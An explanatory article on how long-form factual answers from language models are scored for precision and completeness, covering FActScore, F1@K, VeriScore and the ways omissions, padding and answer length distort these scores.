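# Judging omissions and completeness in long-form factual answers

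## What makes a factual answer incomplete?

A long-form answer is a reply of a paragraph or more, usually to a question that a single name or number can't answer. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and search-engine summaries, write many such answers, on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Most research on the factual reliability of these answers has looked for false or unsupported statements. But an answer can also mislead by leaving out something the reader needed, even if every sentence in it is true.

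An answer can make a claim that is false or unsupported, which is a commission error, or leave out something it should have contained, which is an omission. Completeness is the degree to which an answer contains what its question and its reader require. An answer can have either fault without the other. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists asked a language model questions about their own papers and then judged the replies. Some replies were correct but incomplete. The schema also covers the reverse case, a reply that addresses every part of the question but has errors bad enough to make it useless. The researchers separated the two faults partly because they are fixed differently. A wrong number has to be checked against the source, while a missing one calls for a follow-up question to the model or better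 software for extracting details from the document.

### Claims, precision and recall

Researchers usually check a long answer through claim-level verification, which means splitting it into short factual claims and checking each one against evidence. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set out a version that later evaluations have followed. They asked language models for short biographies of 183 people, split each biography into statements each containing one piece of information, and checked the statements against Wikipedia. The unit has to be smaller than a sentence because one sentence can contain both supported and unsupported claims. In ChatGPT's biographies, sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and four in ten sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it did not.

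A claim is supported if the evidence consulted bears it out, which is not quite the same as being true. If Wikipedia's article on an actress leaves out one of her films, a true claim about that film may count as unsupported. Min and colleagues deliberately accepted this because sources conflict and readers trust different ones.

The share of an answer's claims that have support is its factual precision. The term comes from the study of search, where it has a partner, recall. Suppose an archivist looks for every letter about a shipwreck and brings back eight, all of them relevant, from a collection that holds sixteen. Her precision is 100%, because everything she brought was relevant. Her recall is 50%, because she found half of what was there. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, define both measures for long answers:

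- factual precision = supported claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer
- factual recall = reference facts that the answer covers ÷ all reference facts

Researchers measure what an answer leaves out by scoring recall, the share of reference facts that the answer includes. The reference facts are a list of what an answer to the question should contain, and a person or program must compile them. Researchers can score precision without such a list, using only the answer and a source to check it against.

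### Four kinds of omission

An answer is most plainly incomplete when it leaves out a key fact. A scientist who worked with Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked a model how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The model's answer included the place, the year, and the fact that 8 of the 185 microphones had needed replacing. It left out the main round of testing, which had produced most of the lessons about the array. The scientist called the answer accurate but incomplete.

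A caveat is a condition, exception or degree of uncertainty that limits a statement. "Ibuprofen relieves joint pain" is true, but for a reader who takes a blood thinner, it is incomplete without a warning about stomach bleeding.

An answer can be incomplete because it omits counterevidence, which is evidence against its conclusion. For example, an answer might recommend a food supplement based on two small trials and leave out a larger trial that found no benefit. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, distinguish this from simply missing a fact. They give two illustrations. In one, a precise answer lacks facts more important than the ones it contains. In the other, the sources disagree, but the answer presents one side as undisputed, so readers may reach the wrong conclusion rather than just learn too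 little. Dejl and colleagues argue that either kind of omission can be as harmful as invented facts.

Last, an answer may give a figure without the context needed to interpret it. For example, a salary that has risen by 5% buys less than it did before if prices have risen by 8%.

These kinds of omission can overlap. When asked how the same microphones had performed in measurements before deployment, the model correctly named the four properties that the engineers had measured, such as sensitivity and background noise. It left out the sound frequency and pressure at which they had calibrated sensitivity, and the surroundings in which they had measured the noise. That omission could count as missing detail or missing context. The scientists' objection holds either way, because the readings vary with those conditions, and a reader who learned only the four names would have a misleading picture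 and no reason to suspect it.

### The liver-test ranges

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, answered the question "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" with numerical ranges. The summary did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries ‘as results give misleading information’*, which describes the Guardian's findings. Mathur (2026), in *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*, adds that the values also depend on medication and existing illness. A reader could compare their test results with the ranges, wrongly conclude that nothing was wrong and skip a follow-up appointment.

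Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, also pointed out that the summaries did not warn that people with serious liver disease can get normal results on these tests. Without this caveat, the summaries would mislead even someone who had found the right range for their age and sex.

Google removed the summaries for that question and a close variant, though The Independent noted that slightly different wordings, such as "lft reference range", still produced them. A spokesperson said that the company's clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. The clinicians and Hebditch can both be right, because their finding concerns commission errors and most of her complaint concerns omissions. Mathur mentions another summary from the Guardian's reporting that was simply bad advice,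 because it told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, the opposite of what doctors often recommend. The journalists' searches show that such answers appeared, but not how often.

The charity, now called Liver UK, has since pressed the matter with the government. In November it announced that it had joined Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and others in an open letter calling for safety standards for AI-generated health information (Liver UK, 2026). One aim is for people who use AI to also get information about support services, which concerns completeness rather than accuracy.

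### Why leaving things out is often right

No sensible standard of completeness requires an answer to include everything. The FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label* has twenty entries, several of them repeats, for people who have a higher risk of stomach bleeding, who should not take the drug, or who should ask a doctor or pharmacist first. Some warnings also have exceptions. The NHS's *Pregnancy, breastfeeding and fertility while taking or using ibuprofen* advises against ibuprofen in pregnancy, especially after 20 weeks, but adds that a course of up to three days may be all right, depending on the stage of pregnancy and the reason for taking it. Someone who asked for a one-line reply could reasonably be annoyed to receive all of this.

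According to Jafari and colleagues, the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the query, the level of detail requested and the underlying information need. The query comes first because a true fact can be irrelevant to it. In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, one scientist asked how diffractive optics are made and got an answer that was nearly all correct but covered only their properties and uses. The reader matters too, since a pharmacist who asks about dose spacing for ibuprofen does not need to be told what the drug is.

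Readers notice when an answer says too much. In the study's validation sessions, eight of the ten scientists complained of wordy or repetitive answers before anyone had shown them a list of possible faults. Just as many complained that an answer had missed the main point. Another expert asked only for the main technical proposition of a paper, but the answer also gave its justification and impact. The expert remarked, "I didn't ask for that". A long answer can even have nearly the same effect as an omission, since readers may not get to a warning in the ninth paragraph.

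Dejl and colleagues conclude that, in practice, nobody can define exactly which facts a response must contain, so they measure completeness against a chosen collection of texts. Judging that an answer omits something therefore always depends on a view of the answer's purpose, and two careful people can disagree even when both have their facts right.

### Ibuprofen for a sore knee

In an invented example, someone asks whether to take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The basic answer is that it can help. A reference list drawn from the FDA label and the NHS's *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)* contains ten more facts an answer might include. Four are warnings, classed as essential, and six are practical points, classed as useful but optional. Two answers, A and B, cover the list as follows.

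| Reference fact | Status | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stomach ulcer, now or in the past, raises the risk of bleeding | Essential | Yes | Yes |
| Blood thinners raise the risk of bleeding | Essential | No | Yes |
| People with kidney disease should ask a doctor first | Essential | No | Yes |
| People in late pregnancy should avoid it unless a doctor advises it | Essential | No | Yes |
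| It also comes as a gel or spray for the painful area | Optional | Yes | No |
| Tablets are best taken with or after food | Optional | Yes | No |
| The usual dose is one or two 200 mg tablets, up to three times a day | Optional | Yes | No |
| Doses should be at least four hours apart | Optional | Yes | No |
| Nobody should take tablets for more than ten days without medical advice | Optional | No | Yes |
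| Paracetamol is worth trying first | Optional | No | No |

Each answer also makes three true claims that are not on the list: ibuprofen can help with joint pain, it is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), and shops and pharmacies sell most types of it. All eight claims in each answer are supported, so both answers have a factual precision of 8/8, or 100%. Each covers five of the ten reference facts, so both have a factual recall of 5/10, or 50%.

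B is the better answer because the question doesn't indicate who is asking. A reader with kidney disease would get a dose and a timetable from A but no reason to hesitate, whereas they would learn from B to speak to a doctor. Most of what B leaves out is on the packet and easy to look up, while a person who does not know that blood thinners matter will not think to look. But if the person had written that they were thirty, healthy, not pregnant and on no other medicine, the four warnings would have lost most of their value and A would have been more useful.

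People can disagree about what belongs on the list. Somebody might want to add the ten-day limit, or asthma, which the NHS page lists as a possible reason to avoid the drug. The wording of each warning is also a choice. The FDA's label singles out the last three months of pregnancy, while a safety notice from the FDA (2020) recommends avoiding NSAIDs from 20 weeks. "Late pregnancy" in the example means from 20 weeks. If the list followed the label instead, an answer could get full credit without warning a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant.

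People who build tests for language models also commonly separate essential facts from optional ones. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) presents a test of 1,813 questions and uses three levels of importance. Its average checklist has roughly fifteen points, of which only about six count as critical to the answer. Plain precision and recall ignore this split, so A and B tie on both. Researchers have devised other scores, but only some of them reflect that B is better.

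## Why does checking each claim miss what is absent?

Answers A and B tie on factual precision because of how the measure works, so more careful checking would not separate them. The clearest example is FActScore, the procedure Min and colleagues used for their biographies in 2023. The models they tested are long out of date, but later precision scores mostly follow the same steps.

### Split, retrieve, label, average

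In the automated version of FActScore, a language model splits a biography into short claims. For each claim, software fetches passages from the person's Wikipedia article and gives them to a checking model, followed by the claim and the words "True or False?". The biography's score is the share of its claims that the checking model labels true. The score of the model being tested is the average over all the biographies it wrote.

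Human annotators gave InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, a score of 42.5%. When ChatGPT checked InstructGPT's claims from memory, the score was 82%. When it checked them with passages from Wikipedia, the score was 48%. So retrieval helps to catch false claims, but it doesn't identify missing ones.

Min and colleagues illustrate the problem with a short biography of Mary I of England. It gives the date she became queen, then describes how her father annulled his marriage to her mother, how she lost her place in the succession and how she lived with the humiliation of being declared illegitimate. It never explains how she got back into the succession and took the throne. Its precision is still high, because the calculation includes only claims the biography makes, and the missing part of Mary's life produces no claim to label. The software may have fetched the passage describing her return,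 but it would have used it only to check a sentence about something else.

Counting the missing facts would require a reference list, and Mary's Wikipedia article would need editing before it could serve as one, because it holds far more than a short biography needs. For many questions, such a list is even harder to make. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* gives the example of a question about which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient. A good answer names enough of them, but no particular dish is necessary, so two answers that list different dishes can be equally good.

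### When another claim is worth adding

Suppose an answer makes N claims, of which S are supported, so that its precision is S/N. The writer could add one more claim, which has probability p of being supported. The expected precision would then be (S + p)/(N + 1), and the addition raises the score only if

(S + p)/(N + 1) > S/N

Multiplying out gives NS + Np > NS + S, which simplifies to p > S/N. A new claim therefore raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported is higher than the share of claims already supported. If 8 of 10 claims are supported, adding a claim with a 70% chance of being supported lowers the expected score from 80% to 79.1%, while adding one with a 90% chance raises it to 80.9%.

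An answer without errors has a precision (S/N) of 100%. No claim can be more than 100% likely to be correct, so adding claims never raises that answer's expected score. Removing a claim from an answer raises the expected score whenever that claim is less certain than the average.

The inequality doesn't account for how important a claim is. Answers A and B each have eight supported claims and a score of 1.0. If the writer of A is 95% sure that people with kidney disease should ask a doctor first, adding that warning lowers the expected score to 0.994. Removing all four warnings from B leaves four true claims and a score of 1.0. Because an answer's expected precision is the average of its claims' probabilities, no answer can have a higher expected score than one containing only the claim the writer is most sure of.

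In the biographies that Min and colleagues checked by hand, claims near the end were less accurate than those near the beginning for all three systems, so stopping early would probably have raised the scores. But a shorter answer isn't always more precise. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) describes a model trained to prefer the shortest of several answers. It made very few claims, and its precision was still poor. Dropping doubtful claims raises precision, but a short answer can still consist of doubtful claims.

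A model can also raise its average by declining harder questions, because FActScore leaves refusals out. ChatGPT declined 14% of biography requests, while InstructGPT declined fewer than 1%. Counting each refusal as zero would cut ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT from 16 percentage points to 8. That is arguably too harsh, since "I don't know" is better than an invented biography, but with refusals left out, the average doesn't show how often a model declined to answer.

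Min and colleagues knew about these gaps and advised publishing the refusal rate and the average number of claims next to the score. Their own results show why the number of claims matters. Two small models from 2023, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, scored within a point of each other, at 39.7% and 38.9%, but Alpaca's biographies made about 17 claims each and Vicuna's about 46, according to the documentation for their code (copy on uithub). That works out to roughly 7 supported and 10 unsupported claims per biography from Alpaca, and 18 supported and 28 unsupported from Vicuna.

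### The penalty for very short answers

*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that an answer with one correct fact scores 100%, while an answer with a hundred facts and one error scores 99%. The definition in the FActScore paper doesn't correct for this, but the released code does penalize short answers, though only those with fewer than ten claims. It multiplies their precision by exp(1 − 10/N), where N is the number of claims. The multiplier is about 0.0001 for one claim, 0.37 for five and 0.78 for eight.

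This penalty deals with the one-claim answer, but it depends only on the number of claims, so A and B both drop to 0.78 and still tie. Adding false claims can also raise the score. An answer with eight true claims scores 0.78. If the writer adds two false ones, precision falls to 8/10, but the penalty disappears and the score rises to 0.80.

The penalty seldom matters in practice. According to the documentation, ten claims take up roughly two sentences, and the ranking of models should not change unless some of them consistently write very short answers. A later score, F1@K, includes a target number of supported claims.

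### Deleting claims to guarantee accuracy

A program can systematically delete doubtful claims to raise precision. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) designed a program to make answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model, entirely correct with a probability that the user chooses. The program splits an answer into claims, gives each one a confidence score, deletes those that score below a cut-off, and has GPT-4 write up the rest. For the main results, a claim's score depended on how many of five further answers to the same question contained it.

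The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to set a guaranteed error rate. People label each claim in a set of sample answers as true or false. For each answer, the program finds the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. With 49 sample answers and a target of 80%, it picks the 40th lowest of these cut-offs. The cut-off that a new answer of the same kind needs is equally likely to fall at any of the 50 places in the ranking, so the chosen cut-off has an 80% chance of removing all of that answer's false claims.

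Mohri and Hashimoto tried this on 50 biographies. Only 25% to 30% of GPT-4's original versions were free of errors, and raising that share to 80% meant deleting about half of the claims. Less had to be deleted where GPT-4 was more accurate to begin with. On questions people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points, and on maths problems deleting a tenth brought a similar gain.

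Much of what the program removed was false, and a half-length biography without invented claims is often an improvement. But one biography, of a Colombian high jumper, lost all its content. Only a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine remained, which counts as a correct answer under the guarantee because it asserts nothing false. The biography of an Indian Paralympic high jumper still mentions that he took up sport "despite his condition", but the program removed the sentence about his polio, so the reader never learns what the condition was.

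Mohri and Hashimoto's method assumes that an answer is correct exactly when each of its claims is correct, so deleting a claim can never make a correct answer incorrect. This assumption fails for caveats. If an answer recommends ibuprofen but warns people who take blood thinners against it, the program can delete the warning and still count the rest as correct. Scoring claims by how often they recur could make such deletions more likely, because a true warning that GPT-4 gives in only one answer out of five looks much like a mistake. Mohri and Hashimoto counted the deleted claims but did not rate their importance.

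Their accuracy guarantee also holds only on average over questions like those in the sample, so answers on one subject can fall well below the target. The guarantee may not hold at all if users start asking different kinds of questions.

### Padding an answer with safe claims

The condition p > S/N can also reward longer answers. If half of a biography's claims are supported, adding any claim with a better than even chance of being supported raises the expected score, however little it tells the reader. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating ten times that he is a human.

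Jiang and colleagues tested this by training two models, Mistral 7B and the much older and weaker GPT-2, to write bad biographies. One set of biographies consisted of trivial facts, and the other repeated the same easy facts. The table shows the models' precision on the standard FActScore and with the proposed correction, Core.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
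| Mistral, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.68% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.35% |

GPT-2 writing trivia scores 28 percentage points higher on the standard measure than Mistral writing normally. In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and added padding at the end. With enough padding, the falsified versions scored higher than the originals.

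Core is an extra step between splitting an answer into claims and checking them. It never keeps two claims if one implies the other. For example, "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission" implies that he was a pilot, so Core keeps only one of those claims. Core also gives each claim a weight of −log P, where P is the probability of the claim given facts that hold for anyone with a biography, such as "this person exists". A claim that is nearly certain from those facts alone has a weight close to zero. Core keeps the combination of claims with the highest total weight, and the score is the share of those claims that are supported.

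The correction works well against this kind of padding, but it can also lower the scores of ordinary answers. On medical questions, with a checker that uses web search, the score for Mistral's trivial answers fell from 83.6% to 4.2%, while the score for its normal answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues warn that other tricks may still work, and that Core depends on how well its models detect whether one claim implies another.

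Core selects only from the claims an answer already contains. Every claim in A and B is supported, so both still score 100% whichever claims it selects. Informative claims also aren't necessarily useful. For example, the year ibuprofen first went on sale would get a high weight because it is hard to guess from general knowledge, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to take a tablet for a sore knee.

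### What "citation recall" measures

Some scores with "recall" in their names don't measure omissions. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark for answers with citations, reports citation recall, which is the share of an answer's statements that the cited passages fully support. A second score, citation precision, falls when an answer cites passages that don't help to support its statements. Both scores assess only the statements and citations in the answer. An answer that says only "ibuprofen can help with joint pain" and links to an NHS page supporting that statement has a citation recall of 100%, even though it omits every warning about the drug.

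Checking each claim is still worthwhile, because a citation doesn't prove that a claim is supported. Min and colleagues examined biographies from Perplexity, a search engine that writes answers with citations. About 36% of the supported sentences had a citation, and so did about 38% of the unsupported ones.

The FActScore documentation uses "factual recall" in another sense, for the share of questions a model responds to and the number of claims it makes. Those numbers help identify a model that says very little. But false claims count towards them too, and a biography could contain sixty claims and still leave out the most important fact.

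### The case for measuring precision

One good reason precision remains popular is that people can usually agree on it, since there is no reference list to argue over. When Min and colleagues had two freelancers label the same claims from generated biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on which system had written the biographies. Agreement would probably be lower on more contentious subjects. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they contain few debatable statements, and they advise against using FActScore where the facts are open to debate or the sources often conflict.

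Precision is also cheaper to measure. Checking one biography by hand cost $4, and the automated version cost about $1 per 100 sentences at the prices of the time. Measuring recall with Jafari and colleagues' method requires retrieving documents, extracting facts from them, merging duplicates and rating each fact's importance before comparing an answer with the list. Checking claims still isn't cheap. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) notes that long answers usually contain hundreds of claims, and the more thorough checkers run a web search for each one.

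The most important reason is that precision catches false claims and recall doesn't. Suppose answer B also stated that ibuprofen is safe for people who are allergic to aspirin, which is false and could be dangerous. B would still cover five of the ten reference facts, so its recall would stay at 50%, while its precision would fall from 100% to 89%. Recall has the opposite weakness to precision. Adding a claim can never lower recall, so a writer who cared only about recall would include everything, true or not.

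*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* gives an answer 1 for meeting a check, 0 for missing it and −2 for contradicting it, so that a cautious answer beats a confident wrong one. But the penalty applies only to errors that contradict something on the checklist. If a question asks for a dish that uses a certain ingredient, and the answer names one that isn't on the list of acceptable dishes, the score doesn't change. To find out whether that dish really uses the ingredient, a grader has to check the claim itself.

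## How do metrics with a target number of supported claims work?

Precision alone never penalizes an answer for stopping too soon, and FActScore's penalty for short answers disappears at ten claims. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) proposes F1@K, which combines precision with a substitute for recall. The substitute compares the number of supported claims in an answer with a target number, K, so nobody has to list the facts that the answer should contain.

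### The formula

Suppose an answer makes N claims, of which S are supported.

- precision: P = S/N
- recall: R = min(S/K, 1)
- F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S = 0

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. If precision is 100% and recall is 10%, the ordinary average is 55% but the harmonic mean is 18%. The rule for S = 0 prevents division by zero.

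*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) describes K as a fixed quota, which an answer can fill with any supported claims. So recall in this formula isn't the share of reference facts that the answer covers.

With a target of 12 supported claims, the ibuprofen answers A and B both have a precision of 8/8 and a recall of 8/12, so both score 0.8. They still tie, but removing supported claims now lowers the score. Without its four warnings, B would still have perfect precision, but its score would drop to 0.5.

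### When another claim raises the score

As long as S is no higher than K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(N + K)

If the writer adds a claim that has probability p of being supported, the expected score becomes 2(S + p)/(N + 1 + K). This is an increase only if p > S/(N + K), which is half the current score. For A and B, any claim with a better than 40% chance of being supported is worth adding. If the writer of A is 95% sure of the kidney warning, including it raises the expected score from 0.80 to 0.85, whereas it lowered the expected score when only precision counted.

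This threshold is lenient because the score is always less than 1 below the target, so adding a claim that is more likely to be supported than not always raises the expected score. The threshold is even lower for worse answers. At a score of 0.37, a claim needs only an 18.5% chance of being supported to raise the expected score. F1@K therefore encourages guessing most on topics the writer knows least about, which is hard to defend for medical answers.

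Once an answer reaches the target, recall stays at 100% and only precision can change the score. Adding another claim then raises the expected score only if the claim's chance of being supported is at least slightly higher than the current precision. For an answer with 16 supported claims out of 20, precision is 80% and that chance must exceed 80.4%. If the target for the ibuprofen question were 8 instead of 12, A and B would both score 1.0, and adding the kidney warning to A would again lower its expected score.

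The choice of K can also change which answer scores higher. The table compares two invented answers. The short one has 10 claims, all supported, and the long one has 40 claims, 24 of them supported.

| K | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 17 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

When K is small, F1@K ranks answers by precision. When K is much larger than the number of claims in any answer, the ranking depends almost entirely on how many supported claims each answer has. The long answer in the table ranks first whenever K is above 16, even though it contains 16 unsupported claims.

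### Where the target comes from

Some papers describe K, the target number of supported claims, in terms of what the user wants. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) calls it the number of supported claims up to which a user cares about recall, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it the number of supported facts that a user wants. But researchers often derive K from what models write. According to Jafari and colleagues, Wei and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in answers from a collection of models.

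In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) also use a median, but calculate it separately for each kind of prompt. Their software, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, searches Google for each claim, and has a language model decide whether the results support it. They collected responses from 16 models to 50 prompts of each kind and set K to the median number of claims extracted per response.

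| Kind of prompt | K |
|---|---|
| Detailed factual questions (LongFact) | 32 |
| Biographies | 26 |
| Continuing a passage from a recent non-fiction book | 24 |
| Questions from two Reddit forums (ELI5 and AskHistorians) | 21 |
| Prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT | 11 |
| Factual questions with short answers (FreshQA) | 4 |
| Creative writing | 1 |

Separate targets improve on a single one, since a biography needs more claims than the answer to a trivia question. But all biographies still share a target of 26. If reliable sources contain only ten facts about a little-known painter, a biography that gives all ten and makes no mistakes scores 0.56. Only padding or guesses can raise that score, and a guess raises the expected score if it has a better than 28% chance of being supported.

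Later papers don't always describe VeriScore's target correctly. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) says that K is the median number of supported claims, but Song and colleagues use the median number of all extracted claims, supported or not. If the median answer had 32 claims and the median number of supported claims was 19, an answer with 16 supported claims out of 20 would score 0.62 on the original definition and 0.82 on the other. The original paper also has a mistake in its formula for S, which divides by the number of claims although the text defines S as a count and the rest of the calculation needs a count.

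### Why a median favours longer answers

An answer with exactly K claims has equal precision and recall, so its F1@K equals its precision. An answer with fewer claims scores below its precision, and one with more claims scores above it unless its precision is already perfect. If K is the median number of claims, the shorter half of the answers therefore score below their precision, and most of the longer half score above theirs.

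Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs and say it is debatable whether longer answers should always be preferred. They saw the effect on FreshQA, where GPT-4o gave short, direct answers and Claude 3 Haiku added background. About 74.7% of GPT-4o's claims were supported, against 72.7% of Haiku's, but GPT-4o averaged 3.4 claims per answer and Haiku 5.5. With K at 4, Haiku scored higher. At the same K, an answer with three claims, all supported, scores 0.86, while one with five claims, four of them supported, scores 0.89.

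Two versions of GPT-3.5 show how large the effect can be. The June 2023 version wrote about 16 sentences per response and averaged 56.0 out of 100 across the six main kinds of prompt. The November version wrote fewer than nine sentences per response and averaged 43.5, about the same as the much smaller Vicuna 7B. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to the shorter responses. These models are outdated, but the effect follows from the formula and doesn't depend on the model.

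One remedy would be to make every model write answers of similar length, but Song and colleagues point out that people don't use models that way, and that forcing a model to write more than it needs to can produce more errors.

A target taken from model outputs also reflects the models' flaws. If next year's models are wordier, the median rises and the same answer gets a lower score. If all the models leave out the same warnings, the median is too low and none of them is penalised for the omission. Jafari and colleagues call such targets brittle because model behaviour alone can't reliably show how many facts a good answer needs.

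### A fixed target of 32

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta, sets the target number of supported claims, K, at 32 for every question in its long-form test, LongWiki. The test has 250 prompts generated from Wikipedia pages, such as a request to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion.

Bang and colleagues also changed what counts as support. They wanted to test whether a model's answers are consistent with its training data, rather than true, so they replaced VeriScore's web search with passages from Wikipedia, which most models have presumably been trained on. They report refusals separately and call them false refusals because every question can be answered from Wikipedia.

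They tested 13 models, all from 2024. Four of them show how the target affects the ranking.

| Model | Precision | Recall@32 | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 84.9% | 75.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65.2% | 59.0% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.9% | 74.4% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.8% | 74.1% | 60.1% |

Claude 3 Haiku ranked second of the 13 models on precision but fifth on F1@32, because it made fewer supported claims than models that were wrong more often.

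A target of 32 supported claims is probably too high for some of these prompts. Bang and colleagues discarded a prompt if a trial answer had fewer than four sentences, so a four-sentence answer could be adequate for some of the prompts they kept. In Song and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 made about 2.2 claims per sentence on LongFact. At that rate, a four-sentence answer would contain about nine claims and score only 0.44 even if all nine were supported.

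An answer can score low just because it is short, which matters when researchers treat a low score as a sign of false content. Agnimo and colleagues used LongWiki to test whether a model's uncertainty reveals when it is hallucinating (making unsupported statements). For part of the analysis, they counted any answer with an F1@32 below 0.5 as an error. An answer with 10 supported claims and no unsupported ones would count as an error because it scores 0.48, while one with 20 supported and 28 unsupported claims would not, because it scores exactly 0.50. They also tried other cut-offs, but changing the cut-off can't separate short answers from wrong ones.

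*Lost in Diffusion* (2026) applies F1@32 to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. It uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for checking instead of the Llama models used in HalluLens, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table, even though K is the same.

### How much K moves the results

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues measured how much the target matters. They applied five training methods meant to improve accuracy to the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and scored the results with VeriScore on about 490 biographies and 250 other factual prompts. They also rescored one set of responses with several values of the target, K, each the median from a different group of models.

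One of the five training methods, FAITH, produced a model that answered almost everything in a word or two. The target K for biographies was the median number of claims, which was 5 in a group with five variants of that model and 29 when a single model was scored alone. The same biographies from the untrained Llama model scored 0.442 with a target of 5 and 0.331 with a target of 29. That difference is more than eight times the gain from the best training method in the main comparison, which raised the score from 0.370 to 0.383 with K fixed at 20.

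The models' ranking hardly changed, so K may affect rankings less than scores. But all the models except FAITH wrote biographies of similar length, averaging between 23 and 30 claims, and the ranking is most likely to change when lengths differ. K also affected whether a gain was statistically significant. After the researchers filtered out irrelevant claims, one method beat the untrained model on biographies by 0.017, a significant difference with K at 20. Adding one more training run to the group raised the median to 23, and with K at 23 the difference was no longer significant.

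A high target reduces the penalty for unsupported claims. FactAlign, another of the five methods, has a target of K = 100, set by its developers. Amatya and colleagues compared the released FactAlign model with the one it was built from and found that the score rose from 0.415 to 0.441. On average, supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 per answer, and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. By the formula, about 70% of the improvement came from the increase in supported claims and only about 30% from the drop in unsupported ones, although the drop was larger. An answer with FactAlign's average counts scores about 0.45. Deleting 12 unsupported claims would raise that to 0.49, while adding 12 supported ones would raise it to 0.56.

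The other numbers in the formula are uncertain too. When Amatya and colleagues ran the software twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A wrongly rejected claim can lower both precision and recall, because both are calculated from S.

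### Which claims count towards the target

F1@K gives every supported claim the same credit, however little it helps the reader. With K set to 12, adding the four missing warnings to A would raise its score to 1.0, but so would adding four true statements about the history of ibuprofen.

VeriScore even credits claims that aren't about the subject of the question. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one of Amatya and colleagues' models wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. VeriScore counted several of these general statements as supported, including one that garden designers consider the soil type. In another biography, VeriScore credited the same claim about a woman twice, once as "a community leader" and once as "an community leader".

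When Amatya and colleagues used a language model to filter out irrelevant claims, the precision of models that wrote full-length answers fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the other prompts. The true effect is probably smaller, because only 55% of the removed claims were irrelevant when checked by hand.

Important content can also go uncounted. VeriScore's claim extractor is instructed to skip advice, suggestions and instructions because they can't be proved true or false. That is reasonable for a measure of accuracy, but warnings are often phrased as advice. An extractor that applied this rule strictly would skip three of B's claims: that people with kidney disease should ask a doctor first, that people in late pregnancy should avoid the drug, and that nobody should take tablets for more than ten days without medical advice. It would skip only two of A's,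 about taking tablets with food and spacing the doses. With K at 12, A would then score 0.67 and B 0.59, even though B gives more warnings. An extractor might not be that strict, and rewording the advice as statements of fact would change the result.

### Why researchers still use a target

F1@K penalizes answers that say almost nothing. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, the FAITH model had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model, but its biographies contained only 0.6 claims on average. With K set to 20, its F1@K was about 0.04, by far the lowest result.

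A target is also easy to apply to a new question because it doesn't require a list of the facts an answer should include, which most questions don't come with. In the task from *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, the prompt does supply the claims that the answer must include, and a program can count how many of them appear.

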